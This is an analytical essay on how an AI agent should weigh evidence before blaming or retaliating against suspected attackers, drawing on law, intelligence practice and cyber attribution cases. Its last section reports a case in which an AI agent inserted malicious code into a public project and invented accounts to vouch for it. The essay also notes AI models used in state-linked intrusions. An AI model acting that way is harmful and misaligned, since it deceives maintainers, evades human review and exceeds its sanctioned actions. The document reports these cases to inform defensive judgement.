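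Ross gives a harder case for anyone who rejects statistical evidence. Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses on a route and Red Bus runs the rest. The tyre marks at the scene fit 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's, and a hubcap found there fits 96% of Blue's and 2% of Red's. If the two clues are independent, the odds that the bus was Blue's rather than Red's are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. Refusing to hold Blue liable would be strange, even though all the evidence consists of percentages. Thomson could reply that the bus left the marks and the hubcap, and that they would probably have been different if the bus had been Red's. On that view, the evidence must depend on what the suspect did, but it can still be statistical.

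### Blaming the usual suspect

Suppose the firm's agent knows from industry figures that suppliers' software causes 95 of every 100 deletions like the one it has found. The firm has only one supplier. Before opening any logs, the agent can put the probability of the supplier's guilt at 0.95, which is above its threshold of 0.9 for a public accusation. It would have reached the same figure if an employee had deleted the records by mistake. It would reach that figure again after the next deletion, so the supplier would gain nothing by being careful.

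The agent should still use the industry figure, because ignoring it would make its probabilities less accurate. The figure is a good reason to check the supplier's activity first, or to limit what the supplier's software can delete. Before accusing the supplier, the agent should also require some evidence that would probably have been absent if this supplier were innocent. The credentials in the log meet that condition weakly, because they would have been absent only seven times out of ten if the supplier were innocent. This requirement will sometimes let a guilty supplier escape accusation, but that does the firm fairly little harm if it can prevent further deletions in other ways.

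It may also be unclear what "parties of that kind" means. An unknown AI agent belongs to several groups at once: agents that run on the same model, have the same operator, or use the same platform. Each group may have a different record of bad behaviour, and the statistics alone can't determine which group to use. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts. If an agent there blamed an account because most accounts on the platform misbehaved, it could easily strike back at an operator who had done nothing.

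### The oil platforms

A state that believes another state has attacked it usually responds before any court has looked at the evidence. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice (2003) examined two such responses many years later.

During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral ships suffered heavy damage. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy destroyed one Iranian oil platform and badly damaged another. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later US forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The United States said it had acted in self-defence both times.

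Iran denied firing the missile and suggested that Iraq had done it to draw other countries into the war. The Court held that it didn't have to decide which of the two had fired it. Because the United States had used force, it had to prove that Iran was responsible. It would fail if the evidence fell short, even if no other suspect looked more likely.

The evidence about the missile was poor. The United States had recovered no fragments of it, and the Court found that the satellite pictures of the alleged launch site were not clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer testified ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead, but he had not seen it launch or hit. The Arabic version of his statement left out the direction of flight. Iran's president had threatened the United States about three months earlier, but the Court did not accept this as proof that Iran carried out any later attack. Several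 shipping publications had blamed Iran, but the Court did not know what they had relied on. It recalled an earlier warning that many reports may come from one source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source.

The evidence about the mine was much stronger. Searchers found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines, including mines found aboard an Iranian vessel. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Because both countries were laying mines, evidence that Iran had laid others did not settle who had laid this one. The Court's reasoning resembles Thomson's, although serial numbers found near the explosion are tied to a suspect much more closely than a company's share of the cabs is.

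The United States' justification for attacking the platforms would have failed even with better proof of who was responsible, because the Court was not convinced that the attacks were necessary. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but never about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The Court also found the 1988 operation disproportionate to the mining of one ship, which had not sunk and on which nobody had died. It held that the test of necessity is objective and leaves no room for discretion, rejecting the United States' argument that a state acting in good faith should have some. Iran nevertheless received no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not violated the treaty's protection of trade between the two countries.

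The judgment does not state how strong the evidence had to be, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised this in a separate opinion. She found general agreement only that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence. According to *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), scholars have identified three different standards in the Court's decisions. The case gives an agent no numerical threshold to copy, but it shows that an outside judge may reject evidence that the victim thought strong enough to justify an attack.

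### Countermeasures and the risk of being wrong

States can also respond without using force. One way is a countermeasure, an act that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but that a state may take because another state broke the law first. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as stating existing law.

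Under these rules, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make it stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. The injured state must normally ask the other to comply, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force and must, as far as possible, allow it to resume the obligation it has suspended. It must end the countermeasures once the other state has complied. The plea of necessity is a separate, narrower excuse that applies even if the target did nothing wrong.

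The Commission's commentary adds that if a state takes countermeasures and turns out to have been wrong about the original offence, its honest belief does not excuse it, and it may have to compensate its target. This gives states a selfish reason to be careful. In the deleted-records example, such a rule would make the firm count an innocent supplier's losses as well as its own, even if it did not care about the supplier. But this works only if the mistake comes to light and the firm can afford the compensation.

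Governments have accepted much of this for cyberattacks while keeping control over their evidence. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should substantiate their accusations, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that states need not be absolutely certain but must act reasonably on the information they have. He also warned that a state that misidentifies its attacker may itself be responsible for breaking the law. The Dutch government said in 2019 that the proof required depends on how serious the violation and the planned response are.

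Germany said in a 2021 position paper that states have no general duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution, even when they respond to the attack. Britain said the same year that a state need not always give notice before taking countermeasures. Publishing evidence can expose an intelligence source, and a warning may let the attacker prepare. But without notice or evidence, the accused state cannot point out a mistake in time to prevent the response.

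### Without a hearing, a judge or an appeal

An agent acting on its own judgement is more like a state than a criminal court. In a trial, the accused can challenge the evidence, someone with no stake in the dispute decides the case, and a higher court can correct the result. But the firm's agent works for the victim, collects the evidence, decides what it proves and carries out the response.

The courts' thresholds therefore protect innocent parties much less when an agent doesn't give them a chance to answer. Suppose an agent accuses 100 suppliers, each 91% likely to be guilty, without asking any of them for an explanation. About nine are innocent. If six of those nine could have cleared themselves with their own logs, and no guilty supplier could have done so, asking first would have prevented two thirds of the wrongful accusations.

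An agent can follow some of the same legal procedure. It can tell the suspect what it has found and ask for an explanation, as a state normally should before taking countermeasures. It can pass the evidence to a person outside the investigation, who will be less attached to its conclusion, though someone employed by the victim is not a neutral judge. It can also accept the burden of proof, so that a suspect's failure to reply does not count as proof of guilt.

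The rule that a state acts at its own peril is harder to apply to an AI agent. An agent has no money to compensate an innocent supplier, so its principal has to pay. The Californian law cited in the lawsuit against OpenAI lends some support to this. The supplier would still have to find out who harmed it and be able to afford a lawsuit.

An agent also has no court of appeal above it. The nearest substitute is the requirement to make countermeasures reversible where possible, which favours suspending the supplier's access over publicly accusing the supplier.

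## How do intelligence analysts judge who was behind an attack?

Intelligence analysts, like an AI agent acting on its own judgement, work without a judge or a hearing. They report to people who may have to act before anyone knows the full facts. Under American rules, analysts should distinguish between likelihood, which is how probable a conclusion is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are.

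### From "serious possibility" to percentages

In a March 1951 estimate, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate at the CIA, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A few days later he learned that the State Department's planners thought the phrase meant much lower odds. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

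Kent argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) for tying a few phrases about likelihood to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take 12. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up hope of an official vocabulary.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is the common rulebook on analysis for American intelligence agencies. It gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven ranges of probability and discourages them from mixing the sets.

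| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" still covers a wide range of probabilities. If a firm takes a certain action only when the probability is at least 75%, it can't tell from the word whether to act, so an AI agent should report the number as well.

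Estimates expressed in agreed terms can still be inaccurate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives (believing things that are not true). An investigator with that habit would blame too many suspects. Two minutes of training improved the officials' judgements significantly.

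### Two kinds of 70%

Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the subject. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Suppose the firm whose records disappeared must decide whether to renew its supplier's contract. Dropping the supplier does less harm than a public accusation, so the firm has set the threshold for it at 0.6. Its agent puts the probability that the supplier is guilty at 0.70, but it could have reached that figure in two ways:

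- **Low confidence.** The agent has one log entry and some industry figures, and it has not seen the supplier's own logs. It thinks there is a two in three chance that those logs would raise the probability to 0.95, and a one in three chance that they would lower it to 0.20. The average is 0.70.
- **High confidence.** The agent has spent a month on the case, read the supplier's logs and questioned the staff. It is still unsure because the supplier's agent shared a login with a former contractor, and no surviving record can tell them apart.

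If confidence is high, the firm should drop the supplier, because the probability that the supplier is guilty is above the threshold and more work will not change it. If confidence is low, the firm should suspend the supplier's access and ask for the logs, because it may soon learn that the supplier is probably innocent.

If the firm had to decide immediately and could learn nothing more, standard decision theory would treat the two cases alike. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) accept this but think confidence also matters ethically, because many people object to harming someone without concrete evidence. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it.

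To test whether these distinctions matter to people who make such decisions, researchers gave 223 security professionals at the US National War College three scenarios. In one, analysts thought there was a 60% or 75% chance that rebels were holding hostages in a particular compound. All three parts of confidence affected the answers. When the analysts largely agreed and did not expect to learn much more, support for gathering more information averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale. It rose to 5.2 when they thought their estimate could still change, and to 5.0 when they expected to learn little but disagreed with each other. The second increase is harder to justify, since waiting would probably not have settled the disagreement.

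Friedman and Zeckhauser also compare two presidential decisions. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because analysts had not found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching it. In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave estimates as far apart as 60% and 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama ordered a raid. The agencies had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left if the United States had waited.

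Some people inside American intelligence doubt that analysts can separate confidence from likelihood. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which the government released in 2024, gives "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as an example of nonsense, because the same factors determine both. Hayden's briefing came close to that combination, but it made sense because his certainty came mainly from what he already believed about Syria. An agent that is 95% sure of a supplier's guilt from industry figures alone is in the same position, and by adding "low confidence" it would warn its principal that it has no evidence about this supplier.

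The paper's other, more damaging complaint is that the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. In 2002 American analysts wrongly concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that readers could have taken "high confidence" to mean a 90% probability, or a 60% probability that most analysts agreed on. An agent would do better to state what its estimate depends on and what could change it.

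### Testing the explanations against each other

Analysts often start with the explanation that seems most likely and look for evidence that supports it. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts, warns that most of this evidence usually fits other explanations too. His method, analysis of competing hypotheses, has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who have different backgrounds. Keep an explanation that lacks support until there is evidence against it.
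2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each one. Include anything that should have happened if the explanation were true but did not.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits every explanation.
4. Remove the items that fit all the explanations equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
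5. Take one explanation at a time and try to disprove it. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the best.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to tell the explanations apart. A fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. In the deleted-records example, suppose the agent now discovers that somebody used a staff password to erase the backups of the same records an hour later. Its table might look like this:

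| Evidence | Supplier's agent | Insider | Accident or unknown party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records are missing | + | + | + |
| The deletion happened at night | + | + | + |
| The supplier's credentials are in the log | ++ | + | + |
| Somebody erased the backups with a staff password | −− | + | −− |

The first two rows are useless for choosing between the explanations. The supplier has as many pluses as the insider, but only the insider has no minuses.

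Heuer also allows analysts to replace the symbols with numbers by estimating how probable each item of evidence would be if a given explanation were true. These probabilities are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. After the log entry, the agent's probabilities were 0.70 for the supplier, 0.12 for an insider and 0.18 for an accident or unknown party. If the erased backups have a likelihood of 0.5 under the insider explanation and 0.05 under each of the others, the insider rises to 0.58 and becomes the leading suspect, while the supplier falls to 0.34.

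### Does the method improve judgement?

The experimental results are mostly disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts from the same cohort who had not. Both groups judged the probabilities of several hypotheses in a task with a calculable right answer. The analysts using the method were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with each other.

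*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) looks more closely at how the analysts in that experiment worked. The researchers had randomly assigned the fifty analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it were less likely to take account of base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. Both papers describe the same analysts, so they amount to one fairly small experiment.

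The method tends to neglect base rates because steps 3 to 5 rate how well the evidence fits each explanation, but the table has no row for how probable each explanation was beforehand. If insiders almost never delete records at this firm, an agent that only counts minuses will blame them too readily. The table also makes it easy to count related clues as if they were independent.

The method is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. One experiment found that it did so only for people with no professional experience of analysis, and another found no reduction. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that people showed less bias when the table had hypotheses down the side and evidence across the top, the reverse of Heuer's arrangement.

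Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. An AI agent can easily adjust its own probabilities in the same way. Averaging several models' answers may help less, because models often make the same mistakes, as the coding agents did when they predicted which repairs would succeed.

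These experiments do not settle how useful the method is in a real investigation. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) notes that earlier tests used numerical evidence assumed to be perfectly accurate, whereas an investigator has to decide which clues to trust. A task that supplies the hypotheses also cannot show whether the method helps people think of the right one. An agent could reasonably use Heuer's steps to widen its list of explanations and find diagnostic evidence, then calculate the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

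### From the malware to the government behind it

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree. They divide the work into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intruder got in and what the software did. The operational layer combines those findings with other information to work out what kind of attack it was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. The strategic layer covers who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

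Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next. Investigators can often establish from the files how an intruder got in, but they can rarely learn the motive from software, so a large amount of technical detail does not make the strategic conclusion more certain. They need other sources, such as intercepted calls, and governments have more of these than companies do. When intruders took data from American government networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined computer records with reports from spies and satellite pictures of suspected buildings before they blamed Russia.

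Rid and Buchanan describe several clues that connect the technical layer to people:

- **Working hours.** An American indictment of five Chinese army officers noted that their systems were active during business hours in Shanghai and switched off at lunchtime, at night and at weekends.
- **Language.** Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto, whose control servers were mostly in countries where people do not speak Spanish.
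- **Reused code and machines.** Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, shared uncommon code with a later program, so researchers were fairly sure that the same people had written both.
- **Mistakes.** The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had once used in a post containing his real email address.
- **Resources.** Testing Stuxnet probably required centrifuges like Iran's, which few governments and no private group could easily have obtained.

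"Attributing Cyber Attacks" warns that working hours and language are easy to fake. It also argues that no technical routine can fully calculate or automate attribution, and that mathematical models can hide a lack of insight. This is a fair reason not to trust an AI agent's estimate of 0.70 too much. But numbers can also reveal a disagreement that words would hide. When Obama asked why his advisers' estimates differed, he learned that the adviser who estimated 60% was wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistake about Iraq.

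### Sony Pictures

Rid and Buchanan's article appeared online on 23 December 2014, during a public argument about who had attacked Sony Pictures. A month earlier, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace had wiped thousands of Sony's computers and begun publishing the company's emails and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

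On 19 December the FBI announced that North Korea's government was responsible. It gave three reasons. The malware resembled programs that North Korean hackers had written before. It contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The FBI said it was holding back other evidence to protect its sources.

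Many outside experts, including Schneier, were sceptical. Hackers copy each other's code and use the same hijacked machines, so the published clues also fitted other attackers. The first message to Sony's executives had demanded money without mentioning the film. The security company Norse suspected a former employee, and another company, Taia Global, thought the errors in the attackers' English looked more like a Russian speaker's than a Korean's. These objections showed that the public evidence did little to distinguish between suspects, but they were much weaker as evidence that somebody else had done it.

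More evidence came out in January 2015, when the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, which only North Koreans used. He said he had "very high confidence" that North Korea was responsible. The *New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Their complaint drew on about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. They linked accounts used to target Sony's staff to others used to target a cinema chain that planned to show the film, and to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. North Korea denies involvement, and Park has never stood trial.

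The attribution to North Korea now looks very likely to be right, but the sceptics' doubts were reasonable given the evidence they had. The United States imposed new sanctions on 2 January 2015, before it released the stronger evidence. A firm's AI agent will usually be in the sceptics' position, without spies or search warrants. If it has only familiar code and some shared addresses, it shouldn't accuse anyone, even though the accusation might be correct.

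### When the intruder is an AI agent

Many of the clues Rid and Buchanan describe reveal something about the people who wrote the code or typed the commands. An AI agent can do both, and people other than the attacker may be using the same model.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a team in Shanghai would be active mainly during Shanghai office hours, and a 10% chance that other attackers would show the same pattern. The pattern then has a likelihood ratio of 8. An AI agent can work day and night whoever runs it, so round-the-clock activity has a ratio of about 1 and is almost no help in identifying the attacker. The person running the agent may still start it or approve its next step according to a human routine, but the victim often cannot see when this happens.

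Language is a similarly unreliable clue, because a model can write fluently in many languages. A distinctive coding style, or a mistake that one model often makes, may identify the model without identifying its user. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that groups linked to China used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. Traces of Claude in those attacks would have pointed to an American company's product. Anthropic, which could see how its customers were using the model, said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it published few technical details that outsiders could check.

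An attacker's skill also narrows the list of suspects less than it used to. In 2014 it was reasonable to think that only a few organisations could carry out a long and complex intrusion. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network intrusion of thirty-two steps. Anthropic released this model only to selected organisations in April 2026. A small group with access to such a model could look like a much larger one. Physical resources remain better evidence, because a model cannot supply equipment such as a hall of Iranian centrifuges.

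Even when analysts correctly identify the account behind an attack, they may not know who was using it. A badly configured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to prove its identity. Anyone who copied a token could have acted as somebody else's agent.

The choice of target and the use of any stolen data may still show what the operator wanted. Instructions to the agent may remain on a machine it used. The most direct evidence is often in the model developer's or cloud provider's records of who opened the account, who paid for it and what they asked the agent to do. OpenAI's files similarly helped solve the Hugging Face case. Such records may not exist if anyone can download the model and run it privately.

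The victim's agent should therefore give a separate probability for each level of attribution. It might be 95% sure which model carried out the attack, 60% sure which account ran it and only 30% sure who was behind the account. Being 95% sure of the model would not justify retaliating against anyone, but the victim could use it to decide which developer to ask for records.

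## What if the evidence was planted?

Attackers know which clues investigators look for, and some plant those clues to disguise an attack as someone else's work. Such an attack is called a false flag. Evidence can also point to the wrong party when nobody has forged anything, as American investigators found in 1998.

### Teenagers or Iraq?

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least eleven unclassified US Defense Department computer systems. The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed some sites to weapons inspectors. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, turned to Iraq because the intruders systematically picked military systems just as the deployment began, and came through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few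 internet gateways into Iraq. The FBI told its field offices in a memo of 18 February, *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns.

Kozaryn (1998) reported in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that officials had to decide quickly whether they faced ordinary hackers or an Iraqi attack. The clues pointing to Iraq were weaker than they looked. Hackers regularly tried to break into military computers, so some attempts were likely to coincide with any military build-up, and an intruder from anywhere could pass through Emirnet.

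Investigators collected records from other computers the intruders had used. Harvard University handed over its logs, and a private citizen whose computer the intruders had passed through stopped it from deleting old log entries and gave them to the Air Force. After three weeks, the investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who was guiding them. Nothing in the Archive's account suggests that the three chose Emirnet to incriminate Iraq.

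It is unclear how close the mistake came to causing a physical response. Baliga and colleagues report that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but they do not say what its orders were. The Archive mentions neither the team nor any plan to attack Iraq over the intrusions, and the documents it describes show only a suspicion. On 26 February, Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported that officials said they had no evidence that anyone had tried to disrupt the deployment. The United States was already considering strikes on Iraq over the inspections, so the greater danger was probably that a false belief about the hacking would influence that decision.

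### The Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, and stopped the ski lifts at a nearby resort. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how suspicion fell on three countries. One security company found links to Chinese groups. Another declined to blame anyone but saw similarities to Lazarus, which most researchers believe is North Korean. The *Washington Post* cited anonymous American officials who blamed Russia.

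Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found what looked like conclusive evidence against North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called a Rich header, in most programs they build. It lists the tools used to build the program. The header in the part of the malware that destroyed files exactly matched the header in a Lazarus program, and no other file the company knew of.

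Some of Kaspersky's researchers were still doubtful. Kim Jong Un's sister was attending the ceremony, so North Korea had little reason to disrupt it. Lazarus also protected its programs with passwords of thirty or more characters, but the password here was "123". When the researchers compared the header with the program by hand, they found that the header described a program built with an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the code contained a routine that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a version of the malware built almost two hours after the attack began. Its header was genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to replace it.

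Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea without identifying the real attacker. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had rented servers and hidden their traffic in ways typical of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but it thought someone might be framing Sofacy too. Baliga and colleagues report that, according to American authorities, the attacker was the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which had also used North Korean internet addresses. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, cites the British government's public accusation of Russia in October 2020.

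### Russian spies with Iranian tools

In late 2017 and early 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus. Turla, a group that investigators suspect is based in Russia, was using them alongside its own program, Snake. It was natural to assume that Turla had written all three.

The NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) corrected this, concluding that Neuron and Nautilus were very likely Iranian. The NCSC and its American partners had studied more victims, and in some cases an address linked to an Iranian group had installed the program before Turla's machines connected to it. Turla had broken into the Iranian group's own systems and taken its lists of victims, its login details and the code needed to build its tools. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors, which the Iranians could have pointed out if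 they had been helping. The NCSC judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

Baliga and colleagues describe this as an attempt by the Russians to hide their origin. The advisory mentions only that Turla was gathering intelligence, so the disguise may have been a side benefit. Either way, a victim that found Neuron on its network might have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion before the correction, or Iran for a Russian one afterwards.

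### What a possible forger does to the numbers

In the deleted-records example, the log entry with the supplier's credentials brought the probability that the supplier was guilty to 0.70. That figure was based on only a 0.3 probability that the entry would appear if an accident or an unknown party had caused the deletion. Suppose we raise this probability to 0.7 because an unknown party might be framing the supplier. An insider might also try to frame the supplier.

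| Who might plant the credentials | Supplier's agent | Insider | Accident or unknown party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| An unknown party | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| An unknown party or an insider | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the log entry is equally likely under every explanation, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities are the same as they were before the agent opened the log.

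However, a likelihood of 0.7 is a strong assumption, partly because an accident would not involve planted evidence. Let q be the probability that somebody planted the credentials if the third explanation is right. The likelihood is then q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which reaches 0.7 only if q is about 0.57. If q is 0.05, the supplier's probability falls only from 0.70 to 0.69. An agent can therefore ignore a small chance that the evidence was planted when that evidence was weak to begin with.

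An agent cannot ignore the possibility of forgery when the evidence looks overwhelming. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that another group's malware would carry the Lazarus header by coincidence. The match then seems to have a likelihood ratio of up to 10,000. But if there is also a 2% chance that another group would forge the header, the ratio is at most about 50. More generally, if q is the chance that another group would forge the evidence, the ratio can never exceed 1/q, however perfect the match.

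A second clue may not help. Suppose the agent also finds one of the supplier's software tools on the server that held the records. If nobody were forging evidence, an independent clue as strong as the log entry would raise the supplier's probability to 0.84. But an unknown party that had stolen the supplier's login could have uploaded the tool in the same session. If the tool is as likely to appear when the unknown party is guilty as when the supplier is, it doesn't help the agent choose between them. The odds between the two were 5 to 3 before the agent found any evidence and are still 5 to 3 after both clues.

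The probability that the supplier is responsible rises slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60, because the tool makes an insider less likely. But more clues of this kind, however many, could not raise it above 0.625. The agent should therefore treat clues that one forger could have made together as a single piece of evidence.

### "Somebody framed me"

An agent that always assumes a forger of this kind will never reach its 0.9 threshold for accusing the supplier. A guilty supplier that knew this could delete records under its own name and claim that someone had stolen its login. Baliga and colleagues note that attackers can escape blame by pretending that someone imitated them. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) pointed out that false flags can also discredit honest investigators. A forger may therefore benefit even if nobody believes the forgery.

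A bare claim of having been framed is very weak evidence. If all innocent suppliers and nine in ten guilty ones would make it, it reduces the odds of guilt by only a tenth. But the claim implies other things that the agent can check. If a thief used the login, the cloud provider may have a record of an unfamiliar machine signing in, and the supplier's agent may have been busy elsewhere at the time. There must also be someone who could have stolen the login and had a reason to blame this supplier. If the supplier can't point to any such evidence and the provider's records show that its usual machine signed in, q should be low.

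Kaspersky did this kind of checking. Its researchers suspected a forgery from the start, but they publicly called the header a fake only after showing that it did not fit the code. They then considered whether Lazarus had forged its own mark badly so that investigators would spot the forgery and clear the group. They thought this unlikely, because Lazarus could not have predicted how skilled the investigators would be. If they had missed the forgery, they would have had a perfect match pointing to Lazarus.

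### Evidence that is costly to fake

The value of a clue depends on what a forger would have to do to produce it:

- **Text that anyone can write.** Names, foreign phrases, and timestamps on a machine the attacker controls cost almost nothing to fake.
- **Secrets.** To send commands to the Iranian programs, Turla needed the Iranian group's cryptographic keys. A valid key shows that somebody had the key, and Turla had stolen it.
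- **Details that have to fit together.** The Olympic attackers could copy a header easily, but making the rest of the program agree with it would have meant rebuilding it with the old tools.
- **Records held by separate organisations.** A forger who wanted to mislead the Solar Sunrise investigators would have had to alter the logs at Harvard, at internet providers and on a stranger's computer.

The best evidence about who deleted the records would probably be the cloud provider's own record of which machine connected. If a forger has a 40% chance of getting a false entry into the firm's log but only a 2% chance of falsifying both that log and the provider's records, matching entries in both can have a likelihood ratio of up to 50, compared with at most 2.5 for the firm's log alone.

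A forger will put more effort into a forgery that can achieve more. If a single log entry would make the firm's agent publicly accuse the supplier and end its contract, a competitor could profit by stealing the login. The agent should therefore expect more forgery where its response would be severe, and where an obvious suspect already exists to imitate.

### Witnesses that do not exist

An AI agent can invent people as well as files. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

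In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created several false identities to win approval for it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical report. After someone warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it from one account and claimed from a second to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first so they would seem unconnected. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

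The deception failed because people examined the code instead of trusting what the accounts said about it. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and a human maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It could not tell how far Mythos 5 understood that the people were real.

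The agent invented a witness to defend itself, but it could have used the same method to accuse someone else. If two accounts tell the firm's agent that the supplier deleted their records too, both reports may come from the same source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem, known as a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many identities that vouch for each other. It proposes tying each agent to a verified principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. This would not stop someone from using a stolen identity.

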